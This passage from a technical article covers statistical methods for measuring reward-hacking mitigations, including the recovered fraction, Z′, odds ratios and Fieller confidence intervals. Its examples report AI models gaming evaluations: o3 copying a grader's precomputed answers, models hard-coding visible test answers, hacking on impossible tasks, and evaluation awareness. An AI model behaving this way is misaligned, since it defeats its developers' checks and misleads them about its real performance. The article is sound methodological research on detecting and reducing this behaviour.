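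No derivation supports the figure of 0.5. Bar and Zweifach point out that the 1999 paper mentions successful screens with a Z′ as low as 0.2. They also suspect that a misprint contributed to the rule, since the paper described assays between 0 and 0.5 as "double" instead of "doable". In their simulation of a screen of 40,000 compounds, an assay with a Z′ of 0.5 found 84% of the strongly active ones, and an assay with a Z′ of 0.1 still found 58%. According to ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics* page, screens at the Harvard facility that switch off genes one at a time have been productive even though they often stay below 0.5.

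Z′ is even stricter for mitigation experiments, because it describes how well single measurements separate the two controls, while M is usually an average over several runs, which varies less. Training more models makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't systematically raise Z′. Z′ is also unsuited to baselines whose runs either hack heavily or not at all. If six of ten unmitigated runs hacked in 80% of their responses and the other four never did, Z′ would be about −1.6, even though the loophole plainly has a large effect.

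Widening the gap artificially is risky. Bar and Zweifach got one of their drug-screening assays above 0.5 by using a very high concentration of the substance whose effect they wanted to block, and they now suspect that this hid the compounds they were looking for. A researcher can similarly widen the gap in hacking by telling the model to look for exploits or by making the loophole obvious. R would then measure how well the mitigation handles blatant hacks, which may not be the ones a developer would miss.

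### Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, a narrow gap can make a useless drug look good. If a trial compares a new drug only with an established one and patients do equally well on both, either both drugs worked or neither did in that trial. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline published by the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Even well-controlled trials can lack it. In such trials, effective drugs for depression, anxiety, seasonal allergies and some other conditions often fail to beat a placebo.

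One remedy in the guideline is a trial with three groups, in which patients receive a placebo (corresponding to U), the established drug (L) or the new drug (M). A poor result for the new drug counts against it only if the established drug beats the placebo, which shows that the trial could detect a working drug.

The same reasoning applies to the success criterion in the December 2025 benchmark, which requires that a mitigated model not be significantly worse than the loophole-free one. The benchmark had ample assay sensitivity on the hack rate because its baselines were far apart. But on a task where the unmitigated model rarely hacks, a mitigation that does nothing could also meet the criterion.

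The guideline also gives reasons not to borrow baselines from earlier work. Evidence from past trials counts only if the new trial has similar patients, doses and measurements. The guideline also warns that poor conduct can spoil even a well-designed trial, for example by including patients who lack the disease or would have recovered anyway. A model that never finds the loophole is much like a patient without the disease, because it has no reward hacking for a mitigation to reduce.

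A three-group trial shows assay sensitivity by demonstrating a difference between the placebo and the established drug. This is a much less strict requirement than a Z′ of 0.5. Task B's performance baselines in the table differ by 3.7 standard errors and would meet it, although R on that task moves from 0.5 to 1.0 when L changes by two points. A gap clearly above zero is enough for testing whether a mitigation helps at all, but dividing by the gap requires a more precise estimate of it.

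### A rule for the first runs

A suitable measure of that precision is the ratio of the gap to its own standard error:

k = |L − U| / √(s_U²/n_U + s_L²/n_L)

where n_U and n_L are the numbers of runs. Unlike Z′, k tends to rise as researchers add runs. It also gives a forecast of how precise R will be. If the mitigated runs are as numerous as the runs of each baseline, and all three results vary equally, the standard error of R will be roughly 1/k for any R between 0 and 1. A k of 10 therefore means a margin of about ±0.2 at 95% confidence, and a k of 5 means about ±0.4. A k slightly above 2 can already be enough for a confidence interval with finite ends, but that interval would be too wide to be of use.

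This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Train five models for each baseline, with the same settings, training length and test problems that the mitigated runs will have.
2. Read about 25 of the unmitigated models' responses to confirm that the models are exploiting the loophole and not just misunderstanding the task. Chen and colleagues inspect about that many responses before they admit a benchmark.
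3. Compute the gap and k separately for each outcome.
4. If L is better than U and k is at least 10, plan to report R next to the raw results. If k is between 5 and 10, report R only with its interval. If k is below 5, or L is no better than U, add runs, change the task or report the raw results alone.

The relation between k and the error of R follows from the formula for R, but the cutoffs of 5 and 10 and the number of runs are conventions. The December 2025 benchmark used three runs, which is very few for estimating a spread. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.5 to 6 points. With five runs, the range is about 0.6 to 3 points. These ranges assume that results follow a bell curve, which hack rates often don't.

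For the invented runs in the table, k in Task A is 23 for the hack rate and 9.8 for performance. In Task B, k is 5.2 for the hack rate and 3.7 for performance, so Task B performance fails the check. With six runs of each baseline and the same spread, k for Task B performance would rise from 3.7 to 5.2.

All the runs use the same test problems, so the spread between runs doesn't include the error from having too few problems. With 25 problems and one answer to each, a solve rate of 20% has a standard error of 8 points, which is as large as the performance gap in Task A. The minimum of 25 samples in Chen and colleagues' rules is therefore far too low for a gap of this size.

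A gap can have a large k and still be unimportant. With enough runs, researchers could precisely measure even the difference between hack rates of 2% and 0%. The smallest gap worth normalizing depends on how much harm each hack does.

Researchers who try several tasks or models and keep the one with the widest gap should train new baseline models for the final comparison, because part of that gap is usually luck. ICCB-Longwood, a screening facility, similarly finds that real screens rarely match the quality of the pilot tests.

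A task that fails the check still belongs in the results. For performance in Task B, a paper can give the three solve rates of 17%, 20% and 19% with the number of runs for each, and state that the gap was too narrow to calculate a meaningful R. Entering R as 0 would wrongly count the mitigation as a failure, and leaving the task out would hide that the loophole did little harm there.

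## Choosing how to express the effect

Even when the gap between the baselines is large enough to divide by, researchers can express a mitigation's effect as the difference in percentage points, the relative reduction or the odds ratio instead of R. On a single task with fixed baselines, all four measures rank mitigations in the same order, because each improves whenever M improves. Across tasks with different baselines, they often rank mitigations differently.

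### Four measures of the same results

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. One task requires finding certain identifiers in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found the grading system's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. Thaman then "hardened" the environment by removing such files, moving the grader out of the models' reach, randomizing intermediate outputs and verifying each step. Averaged over all models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Thaman did not retrain the models, so U and M here describe the same models in two environments, but the arithmetic is the same.

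In a second example, Khalifa and colleagues took away up to three quarters of the reward when a hack was detected during reinforcement learning on their arithmetic task. They then tested the model on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, where it could cheat by writing the answers to the visible tests into its code. With the penalty, the hack rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

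| Measure | Formula for the hack rate | Hardening | Penalty, HumanEval | Penalty, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in percentage points | U − M | 5.7 | 23 | 11 |
| Relative reduction | (U − M) / U | 87.7% | 61% | 79% |
| Odds ratio | [M / (1 − M)] / [U / (1 − U)] | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Recovered fraction, if L = 0 | (M − U) / (L − U) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

**Percentage points** show how many hacks a mitigation prevents, which a developer can weigh against its drawbacks. Hardening lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 points, preventing 57 exploits per 1,000 runs. This figure is a poor basis for predictions, though, because the same reduction is often impossible elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exploited the original environment in only 0.6% of its runs, so a 5.7-point reduction would give a negative rate.

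**The relative reduction** is the share of hacks that a mitigation prevents. It suits a developer who wants to predict the effect in a setting with a different hack rate and has reason to think that the mitigation blocks a constant share of hacks. Hardening reduced runs with exploits by 87.7%, or 5.7 points. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model with the most exploits, had a rate of 13.9%. Hardening would lower this to 1.7% if the relative reduction were constant, or to 8.2% if the reduction in points were constant. One weakness of the relative reduction is that it depends on which outcome the researchers count. Hardening increased runs without exploits by only 6.1%, from 93.5% to 99.2%.

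**The odds ratio** avoids both problems. The odds of a hack are the hack rate divided by the rate of not hacking, so a hack rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds by a constant never produces a rate below 0% or above 100%, and counting clean runs instead of hacks just inverts the ratio. This makes odds ratios convenient for statistical models that analyze many tasks with different baselines together. When hacks are rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as M / U, and it predicts 1.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two differ greatly when hacks are common. For a model that hacks in 80% of its runs, the odds ratio from the hardening experiment predicts a rate of 32% after hardening, while the relative reduction predicts 10%.

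Odds ratios are also hard to interpret and very sensitive near the ends of the scale. Wu and Tang's unmitigated Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its responses, or odds of 999 to 1. At 99.5% the odds would be 199 to 1, so a difference of 0.4 percentage points in U would change the odds ratio by a factor of about five.

**The recovered fraction** measures how close the mitigation came to matching the effect of removing the loophole, which helps a developer decide whether to look for a better mitigation. For the hack rate, it often equals the relative reduction. If loophole-free models never hack, L is 0 and the formula becomes (M − U) / (0 − U) = (U − M) / U.

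R and the relative reduction differ when the hack rate without the loophole is above zero, for instance because a detector flags some honest answers. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues' model had a hack rate of 3% before their training. If a loophole-free run also ended at 3%, R would be 0.66 instead of 0.61. On LeetCode, an L of 3% would raise R from 0.79 to 1.

The percentages from Khalifa and colleagues need some caution with any measure. A drop of 23 points means 23 fewer hacks per 100 solutions that pass the visible tests, not per 100 attempts. A language model also labeled the solutions, and people agreed with its labels in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set. Labeling errors matter most when rates are low. If the true rate on LeetCode after the penalty were 4% instead of 3%, the relative reduction would fall from 79% to 71%, while the reduction in points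 would only fall from 11 to 10.

### Why rankings reverse

The penalty worked better on HumanEval when measured in percentage points, but better on LeetCode by every other measure in the table. The reduction in percentage points equals the relative reduction multiplied by U, and U was 2.7 times as high on HumanEval, which more than made up for the smaller relative reduction there.

Thaman compared standard tasks with harder versions that offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to complete honestly. Two of the models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining data but were trained differently after that. On the harder tasks, the exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% for V3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's rate rose by more percentage points (8.4 against 3.3), but V3's rate grew by a larger factor (6.5 against 1.6), so whether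 difficulty affected R1-Zero more than V3 depends on whether the effect is expressed as a difference or a ratio.

It's also unclear whether Thaman's four defenses overlap or reinforce each other. Applied one at a time, they lowered the exploit rate of 6.5% by 2.4, 1.3, 2.7 and 2.1 points. These reductions add up to 8.5 points, which is more than the original rate, so in points the defenses achieved less together than the sum of their separate effects. But if we multiply the shares of exploits that each defense left in place, we get an expected combined rate of 1.3%. The actual rate was 0.8%, so by this calculation the defenses achieved slightly more together than expected, although chance could explain a difference this small.

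Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Many interactions depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an invented memory experiment in which people answer less accurately after 20 seconds than after 5, and accuracy drops more in one condition than in the other. The larger drop does not necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, and how that relates to the quality of the information in memory is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relation. Under two of them, people do forget faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under the third, they forget equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, they forget faster in the other condition.

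Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example in which equal increases in speed save different amounts of time. On a 100 km trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 km/h instead of 60 saves only about 14.

An interaction is removable if stretching or compressing the scale, without changing the order of the values, can make it disappear. The difference between HumanEval and LeetCode is removable because raising all four hack rates to the power 0.4 gives a reduction of 0.21 on both. Nobody would report results on such a scale, but the calculation shows that the order of the four rates doesn't determine where the penalty worked better. An interaction is not removable if the effect changes direction, such as when a mitigation reduces hacking on one task and increases it on another.

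Few researchers seem to take this into account. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. They also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a graph of a removable interaction and a conclusion about memory drawn from it, and only four recognized the problem. None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned it.

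*Buy three but get only two* (2014) extends Loftus's argument. An experiment with two factors, each at two levels, has three effects to estimate, one for each factor and one for their interaction. The smallest is always uninterpretable, because a nonlinear scale could have produced it. In the DeepSeek comparison, the smallest effect in points is the interaction between model and difficulty. The more recent *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor and ceiling among the situations where scaling decisions matter. Hack rates have both features, since each response either is or isn't a hack and the rate must be between 0% and 100%.

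For some decisions, the right scale is clear. If every hack does about the same harm, a developer who wants to reduce that harm should compare percentage points, and the penalty prevented more hacks per 100 passing solutions on HumanEval than on the other problem set. The right scale is less clear when researchers use hack rates to infer something they can't observe, such as how strongly a model is inclined to cheat. In that case, it's safer to report that the penalty reduced hacking on both problem sets than to claim that it worked better on one.

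### A measure that can look perfect when the agent fails

The measures so far are based on a hack rate or task performance. Some papers instead measure the gap between the reward an agent receives and the reward it deserves. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports that a new training method reduced this gap by 95.9%.

The method gives less weight to rewards when the agent's value estimates disagree, or when simulated human raters do. In one test, an agent moves around a grid, losing 0.1 points per step and earning 10 for reaching a goal. The grid also contains a trap that gives 4 points per visit but lowers the agent's true return. Singha defines the gap as the absolute difference between the observed return, which includes the trap rewards, and the true return. An ordinary agent had an observed return of 57.8 and a true return of −19.8,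 a gap of 77.6. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 for the new method.

The gap between the two returns can be small even when both are low. An agent that wandered for all 40 permitted steps without touching the trap or the goal would lose 4 points by either measure, so its gap would be zero and the reduction would be 100%. The new method's average true return was −4.0, the same as this agent's. Walking directly to the goal would have earned roughly 8 or 9 points, depending on the size of the grid.

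The figure of 3.2 also conflicts with the paper's averages. Under the new method, the average observed return was 9.1 and the average true return was −4.0. The difference is 13.1, which would make the reduction 83%. Averaging the gaps of individual runs can't explain the 3.2, because the average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference between the averages.

The recovered fraction for the true return is less encouraging. If an agent trained without the trap would earn about 9 points, R is (−4.0 + 19.8) / (9 + 19.8), or about 0.55. The method prevented a lot of harm by keeping the agent out of the trap, but the agent apparently didn't learn to reach the goal.

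A test on a larger grid supports the same conclusion. The method reduced trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes, and the agent's average reward was 1.23. Singha says this reward is low by design because the agent avoids the traps, but an agent that avoided the traps and reached the goal would have earned about 8 points.

Hack rates have the same weakness. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic task, every response that passes the tests is either a true solution or a hack, so the pass rate minus the true solve rate is essentially the hack rate. The strict instruction kept this difference below 20 points, even though it left the model solving nothing. Prompts like this one also suppressed hacking faster than the reward penalties did, so they would look better to anyone who tracked only hacking. But with the penalties, the true solve rate recovered and kept improving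 during training.

### Hack rates in system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and risks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of findings from the card, lists hack rates on tasks that have no honest solution. It covers Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, each tested with and without a prompt that discourages hacking.

| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
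|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Discourages hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Discourages hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These are raw rates, and neither point of comparison is a loophole-free baseline. Successive models usually differ in many ways, so the fall from 45.0% to 37.5% can't be credited to any particular mitigation. The prompt's effect is easier to isolate because the model stays the same. On the coding tasks, the prompt reduced hacking more in the newer model by every measure: 17.5 percentage points versus 7.5, a relative reduction of 47% versus 17%, and an odds ratio of 0.42 versus 0.73. On the computer-use tasks, it reduced hacking in Mythos Preview but increased it in Opus 4.6. Unless that increase was due to chance, the prompt's effect differs between the models on any scale.

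Impossible tasks have a natural target of 0%, which partly makes up for the missing baseline. The relative reduction then measures how much of the way to zero a model has come. But a model that gave up on every difficult problem would also reach 0%. Impossible tasks can't be used to detect this, so they need to be paired with solvable ones.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 similarly reports how often a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. Cheema (2026), discussing these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Estimating that would require comparing the model's behavior with and without the awareness,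 just as estimating the effect of a mitigation requires an unmitigated baseline.

A loophole-free baseline for a leading model would be very expensive, because the developer would have to train a second copy on repaired tasks. Training a small model on both the original and the repaired tasks is affordable, but the resulting R might not apply to the large one. Reporting raw hacking rates with and without a specific safeguard is a more realistic standard for system cards.

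### The case for and against normalizing

Normalizing is most useful for task performance, where neither zero nor 100% is a sensible target. With Wu and Tang's mitigation, Phi-4-mini solved only 12.0% of the LeetCode problems, but R was 0.77, and a perfect mitigation would have added just 3.2 percentage points. Making the model much better at coding would therefore require improving its general ability rather than working further on the loophole, a conclusion that can't be drawn without L.

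For one task, the three raw results, 1.2%, 12.0% and 15.2%, support the conclusion as well as R does, since R only adds a division. With twenty tasks, readers can't easily keep sixty numbers in mind, and they will probably compare the mitigated results with each other, which is misleading when the tasks differ in difficulty. R makes comparisons between tasks fairer, though averaging it over tasks creates other problems.

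One argument for reporting only raw rates is that they better reflect what users experience. In the invented Task A, a model with an R of 1 would still fail on 80% of the problems, as the loophole-free model does, even though an R of 1 may suggest that the problem is solved. R also depends on the unmitigated model, which no one would deploy. If the mitigated model solves 17% and the loophole-free model 20%, R is 0.625 when the unmitigated model solves 12%, and 0.8 when it solves 5%. A researcher could therefore raise R without improving the mitigated model, by choosing a task on which unmitigated training goes especially badly. Doctors have had similar difficulties with percentage improvement, which depends on how ill the patients were at the start.

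Dropping R doesn't remove this dependence on U. In the same example, the improvement rises from 5 to 12 points, and the relative improvement rises even more steeply. Only M and the shortfall, L − M, stay the same. The shortfall, 3 points in both cases, may be the most useful raw figure for someone deciding whether to improve the mitigation, but, like R, it requires a loophole-free run.

The critics are right that R can't replace the raw results, but their argument for leaving it out is less convincing. When the baselines' task performance differs enough, R saves readers from making the comparison themselves. For hack rates with an L of about zero, "relative reduction" is a plainer name for the same number.

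Researchers should choose their measure before they see the mitigated results. Otherwise they could look at figures like those for HumanEval and LeetCode, decide which problem set they want the mitigation to have worked better on, and pick a standard measure that shows it did.

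## Confidence intervals for a recovered fraction

In the invented Task A, R for task performance is (17 − 12) / (20 − 12) = 0.625. If the researchers retrained all the models with new random seeds, each solve rate would differ slightly, and so would R. A confidence interval quantifies this uncertainty. A method for computing 95% intervals has the right coverage if, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of its intervals contain the true value.

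For a single average such as M, the usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. R needs a different method because it is a ratio, and its denominator is as uncertain as its numerator. The examples below assume that U, L and M each have a standard error of 1 point, larger than in the invented runs used earlier to check the gap. They also assume that the errors are roughly normal, which often isn't true of hack rates.

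### Why dividing by a noisy gap causes trouble

If U and L each have a standard error of 1 point, the gap between them has a standard error of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points. The gap of 8 points in Task A is 5.7 standard errors, so repeating the experiment would almost never produce a gap close to zero. In Task B, where the three solve rates are 17%, 20% and 19%, the gap is 3 points, or 2.1 standard errors. If these are the true values, the loophole-free model would do worse than the unmitigated one in about 1.7% of repetitions. In some others, the gap would be a few tenths of a point, and R could be 10 or more.

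Extreme values of R are rare but large enough to dominate an average. With a normally distributed gap, values of R above 1,000 are about a tenth as likely as values above 100, but they are ten times as large. Each further factor of ten therefore adds about as much to the average as the one before, and the total does not converge. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has neither an expected value nor a variance. In the worst case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both have a true value of zero, the average of a thousand such ratios is as unpredictable as a single one.

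Measured solve rates are not exactly normal because they come from a limited number of answers. The gap between the two baselines can therefore be exactly zero, which leaves R undefined, though a nonzero gap can't be arbitrarily small.

Even when the gap is safely away from zero, the calculated R is slightly biased. If s_U, s_L and s_M are the standard errors of the three averages, a second-order approximation gives

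bias ≈ [R(s_L² + s_U²) − s_U²] / (L − U)²

With equal standard errors, R tends to be too high if the true value is above 0.5 and too low if it is below. The bias is about 0.004 in Task A and 0.04 in Task B, small compared with the random error. Franz reports that proposed corrections do little better in practice than the plain ratio.

Calculating R for each seed and then averaging makes matters worse. Suppose the averages in Task B came from these three seeds:

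| Seed | U | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 19% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 17% | 20% | 18% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 18% | 19% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Average | 17% | 20% | 19% | 0.98 |

Averaging the three fractions gives 0.98, which suggests that the mitigation is as good as a repair, while computing R from the averaged solve rates gives 0.67. Most of the difference comes from seed 3, whose gap is only 1 point. Grouping the models by seed is also arbitrary, because separately trained models with the same seed number often have little else in common, and a different grouping would give a different average.

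Franz calls this the index method and found it in almost all the example studies he collected from psychology and neuroscience. In his simulations, its intervals missed the true ratio more often when the sample grew from 20 to 500, because the extra data narrowed them without removing the bias.

### The shared unmitigated baseline

U appears in both the numerator and the denominator of R. If chance makes the unmitigated result one point too low, M − U and L − U both come out one point too high. Their errors are therefore correlated, and the general rule for covariances gives

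Cov(M − U, L − U) = Cov(M, L) − Cov(M, U) − Cov(U, L) + Var(U)

If the three sets of runs are independent, the first three terms are zero and the covariance is Var(U), or s_U². With equal standard errors, the correlation between the numerator and the denominator is 0.5.

The same structure occurs in other fields. *Gas-surface scattering and collisional feedback in rarefied hypersonic flow* (2026), a study of simulated air flow over a plate, estimates the ratio (A − B)/(A − C) and also sets the covariance of the numerator and denominator equal to the variance of the shared result A.

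Leaving out the covariance would overstate the uncertainty in Task A by about a third. It's easy to avoid the mistake by rewriting the quantity that the next calculation needs. For any number r,

(M − U) − r(L − U) = M − rL − (1 − r)U

Each result now appears only once, so the variance is simply

v(r) = s_M² + r²s_L² + (1 − r)²s_U²

This formula also shows which runs contribute most to the uncertainty in R. With r set to 0.625, the three terms are 1, 0.39 and 0.14, so the mitigated runs contribute 65% of the variance in Task A, the loophole-free runs 26% and the unmitigated runs 9%. For a mitigation with an R near 1, errors in U have little effect on R, while errors in L affect it as much as errors in M. If single runs vary equally in all three conditions, the best way to divide 16 runs in Task A is 8 mitigated, 5 loophole-free and 3 unmitigated. The standard error of R would be only about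 7% lower than with an equal split, and three unmitigated runs are very few for estimating how much such runs vary.

In Chen and colleagues' closed fraction, s_L is 0 because the ceiling is fixed, but uncertainty in the untrained model's score still affects both the numerator and the denominator.

Independence is a reasonable assumption if the standard errors describe only the variation between separately trained models. If they also include uncertainty from the limited set of test problems, the three results are not independent, because an easy set raises them all. Researchers can then compute m − rl − (1 − r)u for each problem, where m, l and u are the mitigated, loophole-free and unmitigated solve rates on that problem, and use the variance of the average of these values in place of v(r).

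### Deriving Fieller's interval

The standard confidence interval for a ratio is Fieller's (1940) interval, which avoids the ratio's awkward distribution by working with a difference.

If r is the true recovered fraction, the true value of M − U is exactly r times the true value of L − U. The measured difference

d(r) = (M − U) − r(L − U)

then has an expected value of zero. It is also approximately normal, because it is a weighted sum of three approximately normal averages. Dividing it by its standard error, √v(r), gives a quantity that lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of repetitions, however small the gap is.

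Fieller's method tests every possible value of r in this way and keeps those that are compatible with the data, meaning those for which

d(r)² ≤ q²v(r)

where q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The true R passes this test in 95% of repetitions, so the set of values that pass has 95% coverage. Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, describe the method in the same terms, as a t-test that the researcher applies to each candidate ratio.

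There's no need to try the values one by one. Multiplying out the inequality and collecting the powers of r gives

ar² − 2br + c ≤ 0

with

- a = (L − U)² − q²(s_L² + s_U²)
- b = (M − U)(L − U) − q²s_U²
- c = (M − U)² − q²(s_M² + s_U²)

If a is positive, the values that satisfy the inequality lie between the two solutions of the quadratic equation:

[b − √(b² − ac)] / a and [b + √(b² − ac)] / a

In Task A, M − U is 5, L − U is 8 and q² is 3.84. This gives a = 64 − 7.68 = 56.32, b = 40 − 3.84 = 36.16 and c = 25 − 7.68 = 17.32. The square root is 18.22, so the interval runs from (36.16 − 18.22)/56.32 = 0.32 to (36.16 + 18.22)/56.32 = 0.97. The data are therefore consistent with the mitigation recovering anything from about a third of the gap to nearly all of it. The interval extends slightly further above the point estimate of 0.625 than below it, because R rises more if the true gap is smaller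 than measured than it falls if the gap is larger by the same amount.

In Task B, M − U is 2 and L − U is 3, so a = 1.317, b = 2.159 and c = −3.683. The interval runs from −0.70 to 3.98. These results are compatible with a mitigation that made the model considerably worse or one that improved it almost four times as much as removing the loophole.

Clinical trials that compare a new drug with an established drug and a placebo use the same ratio. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Conducting the non-inferiority test for the means with unknown coefficient of variation*, credit earlier statisticians with Fieller intervals for this ratio, whether or not the groups have equal variances. Such trials usually aim to show that the new drug achieves at least a given share, such as 80%, of the established drug's advantage over the placebo. The corresponding question for a mitigation is whether R exceeds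 0.8. If higher scores are better and L is known to exceed U, this is equivalent to M − 0.8L − 0.2U being above zero, which a researcher can test without dividing.

The recovered fractions of two mitigations on the same task differ by (M₁ − M₂)/(L − U), which is zero exactly when M₁ equals M₂. An ordinary test of the difference between the two mitigated results is therefore enough to show whether one mitigation is better.

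### When the interval has no ends

The interval has two finite ends only if a is positive, which requires the gap to be more than q times its standard error. This means the two baselines must differ significantly at the level that corresponds to the interval. Task B only just meets this condition, with a gap of 2.12 standard errors. Its interval is so wide because the formulas for both ends divide by a, which is very small here.

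If a is negative, two outcomes are possible. Suppose the loophole-free model in Task B had solved 19% instead of 20%. The gap would be 2 points, or 1.4 standard errors, and b² − ac would be negative. The 95% confidence set would then contain every value of r, because all of them would satisfy the inequality.

If the mitigated model had also solved 23% instead of 19%, b² − ac would be positive, and the set would include every value except those between −5.76 and 1.33. It would have this shape because the mitigated model is clearly better than the unmitigated one, but the data don't show which baseline is better. If the gap is positive, the mitigated model improved by more than the gap, so R is well above 1. If the gap is negative, R is a large negative number.

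von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain all three outcomes with a diagram. The horizontal axis shows L − U and the vertical axis M − U, so an experiment's result is a point, and R is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Around the point they draw an ellipse whose size and shape represent the uncertainty. The slopes of all lines through the origin that touch or cross the ellipse form the confidence set.

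- If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, these slopes lie between two finite limits.
- If it reaches the vertical axis but does not contain the origin, the lines include the vertical one. Close to it, slopes are extremely large and positive on one side and extremely large and negative on the other, so the set excludes only a middle range.
- If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin crosses it, and the set excludes nothing.

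They also prove that, for pairs of normally distributed measurements, this construction has exactly the stated coverage and always gives the same set as Fieller's formula.

### The delta method, the bootstrap and exact baselines

Most researchers use simpler methods, such as the delta method (also called the Taylor method), which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation around the measured values. The standard error of R is then √v(R) divided by the size of the gap, and the interval is R ± 1.96 standard errors. In Task A, v(R) is 1.53, so the standard error is √1.53/8 = 0.155 and the interval is 0.32 to 0.93. In Task B, the standard error is 0.416 and the interval is −0.15 to 1.48.

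The earlier rule that the standard error of R is roughly 1/k, where k is the gap divided by its standard error, also follows from the delta method. With equal standard errors, the formula becomes √(1 − R + R²)/k, and the square root is between 0.87 and 1 when R is between 0 and 1.

The ordinary bootstrap resamples the measured runs with replacement many times and calculates R for each resample. The middle 95% of these values form the interval. With many runs, the resampled averages are close to normal, so we can calculate the interval the bootstrap would approach in each task. In Task A, this interval agrees with Fieller's because the resampled gap is almost never near zero. In Task B, its upper limit is about 2.5, well below Fieller's 3.98.

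A third approach is to treat both baselines as exact, so only M contributes uncertainty. The standard error is then s_M/(L − U), which is 0.125 in Task A and 0.333 in Task B.

| Method | Task A (R = 0.625) | Task B (R = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Fieller | 0.32 to 0.97 | −0.70 to 3.98 |
| Delta method | 0.32 to 0.93 | −0.15 to 1.48 |
| Ordinary bootstrap, many runs | 0.32 to 0.97 | −0.7 to 2.5 |
| Baselines treated as exact | 0.38 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 1.32 |

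In Task B, treating the baselines as exact gives an interval just above zero, which wrongly implies that the mitigation certainly helped. M − U is 2 points with a standard error of 1.41, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The method is also unreliable when the gap is wide. If all three results are equally uncertain and the true R is 0 or 1, nominal 95% intervals contain R only about 83% of the time.

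This mistake is common in fields that routinely use baselines. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (Kalibera and Jones, 2020) examined 122 papers on programming languages and computer systems from 2011. Of these, 65 reported a change in speed as a ratio of execution times, but only three gave the uncertainty of the ratio. One of the three was Kalibera and Jones's own paper, and the other two seemed to divide the new system's uncertainty by the old system's average as if that average were exact.

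Franz compared the methods in simulations. He drew numerators and denominators from normal distributions with known averages, calculated 95% intervals from samples of 20 or 500 pairs, and counted how often they contained the true ratio. Intervals from Fieller's method contained it close to 95% of the time throughout. The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap were accurate when the denominator was clearly different from zero but failed when it was not. Treating the denominator as exact failed whenever the denominator varied more, relative to its size, than the numerator did, even if the denominator was far from zero.

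As a rule of thumb, Franz accepts the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator. This ratio is 0.18 in Task A but 0.47 in Task B, so neither method is suitable for Task B.

The two methods give very different intervals in his worked example, which uses three pairs of measurements from a study of retinal nerve cells. The ratio is 1.88. The delta method gives an interval from −1.88 to 5.64, while Fieller's runs from −0.02 to 498.75. The denominator is only just significantly different from zero, so very large ratios are consistent with the data, but the delta method's interval excludes them.

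The delta method is usually close enough when the gap is at least five standard errors, which the earlier check requires for reporting R. Fieller's method is still the better default because it takes only a few more lines of code and shows when the gap is too narrow.

Some bootstrap methods also avoid the problem. One, proposed by J. T. Gene Hwang in 1995, bootstraps d(r)/√v(r) instead of R. It uses the resampled values to replace 1.96 with a more suitable number, then solves the quadratic equation as before. Franz prefers this method when results aren't normal, although its coverage was slightly too low with fewer than 15 pairs.

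von Luxburg and Franz offer a cruder alternative that needs only separate intervals for M − U and L − U. If each has 97.5% coverage, dividing one by the other gives at least 95% for the ratio. The price is a much wider interval, which in Task A runs from 0.16 to 1.69.

### Why a method must sometimes give an unbounded interval

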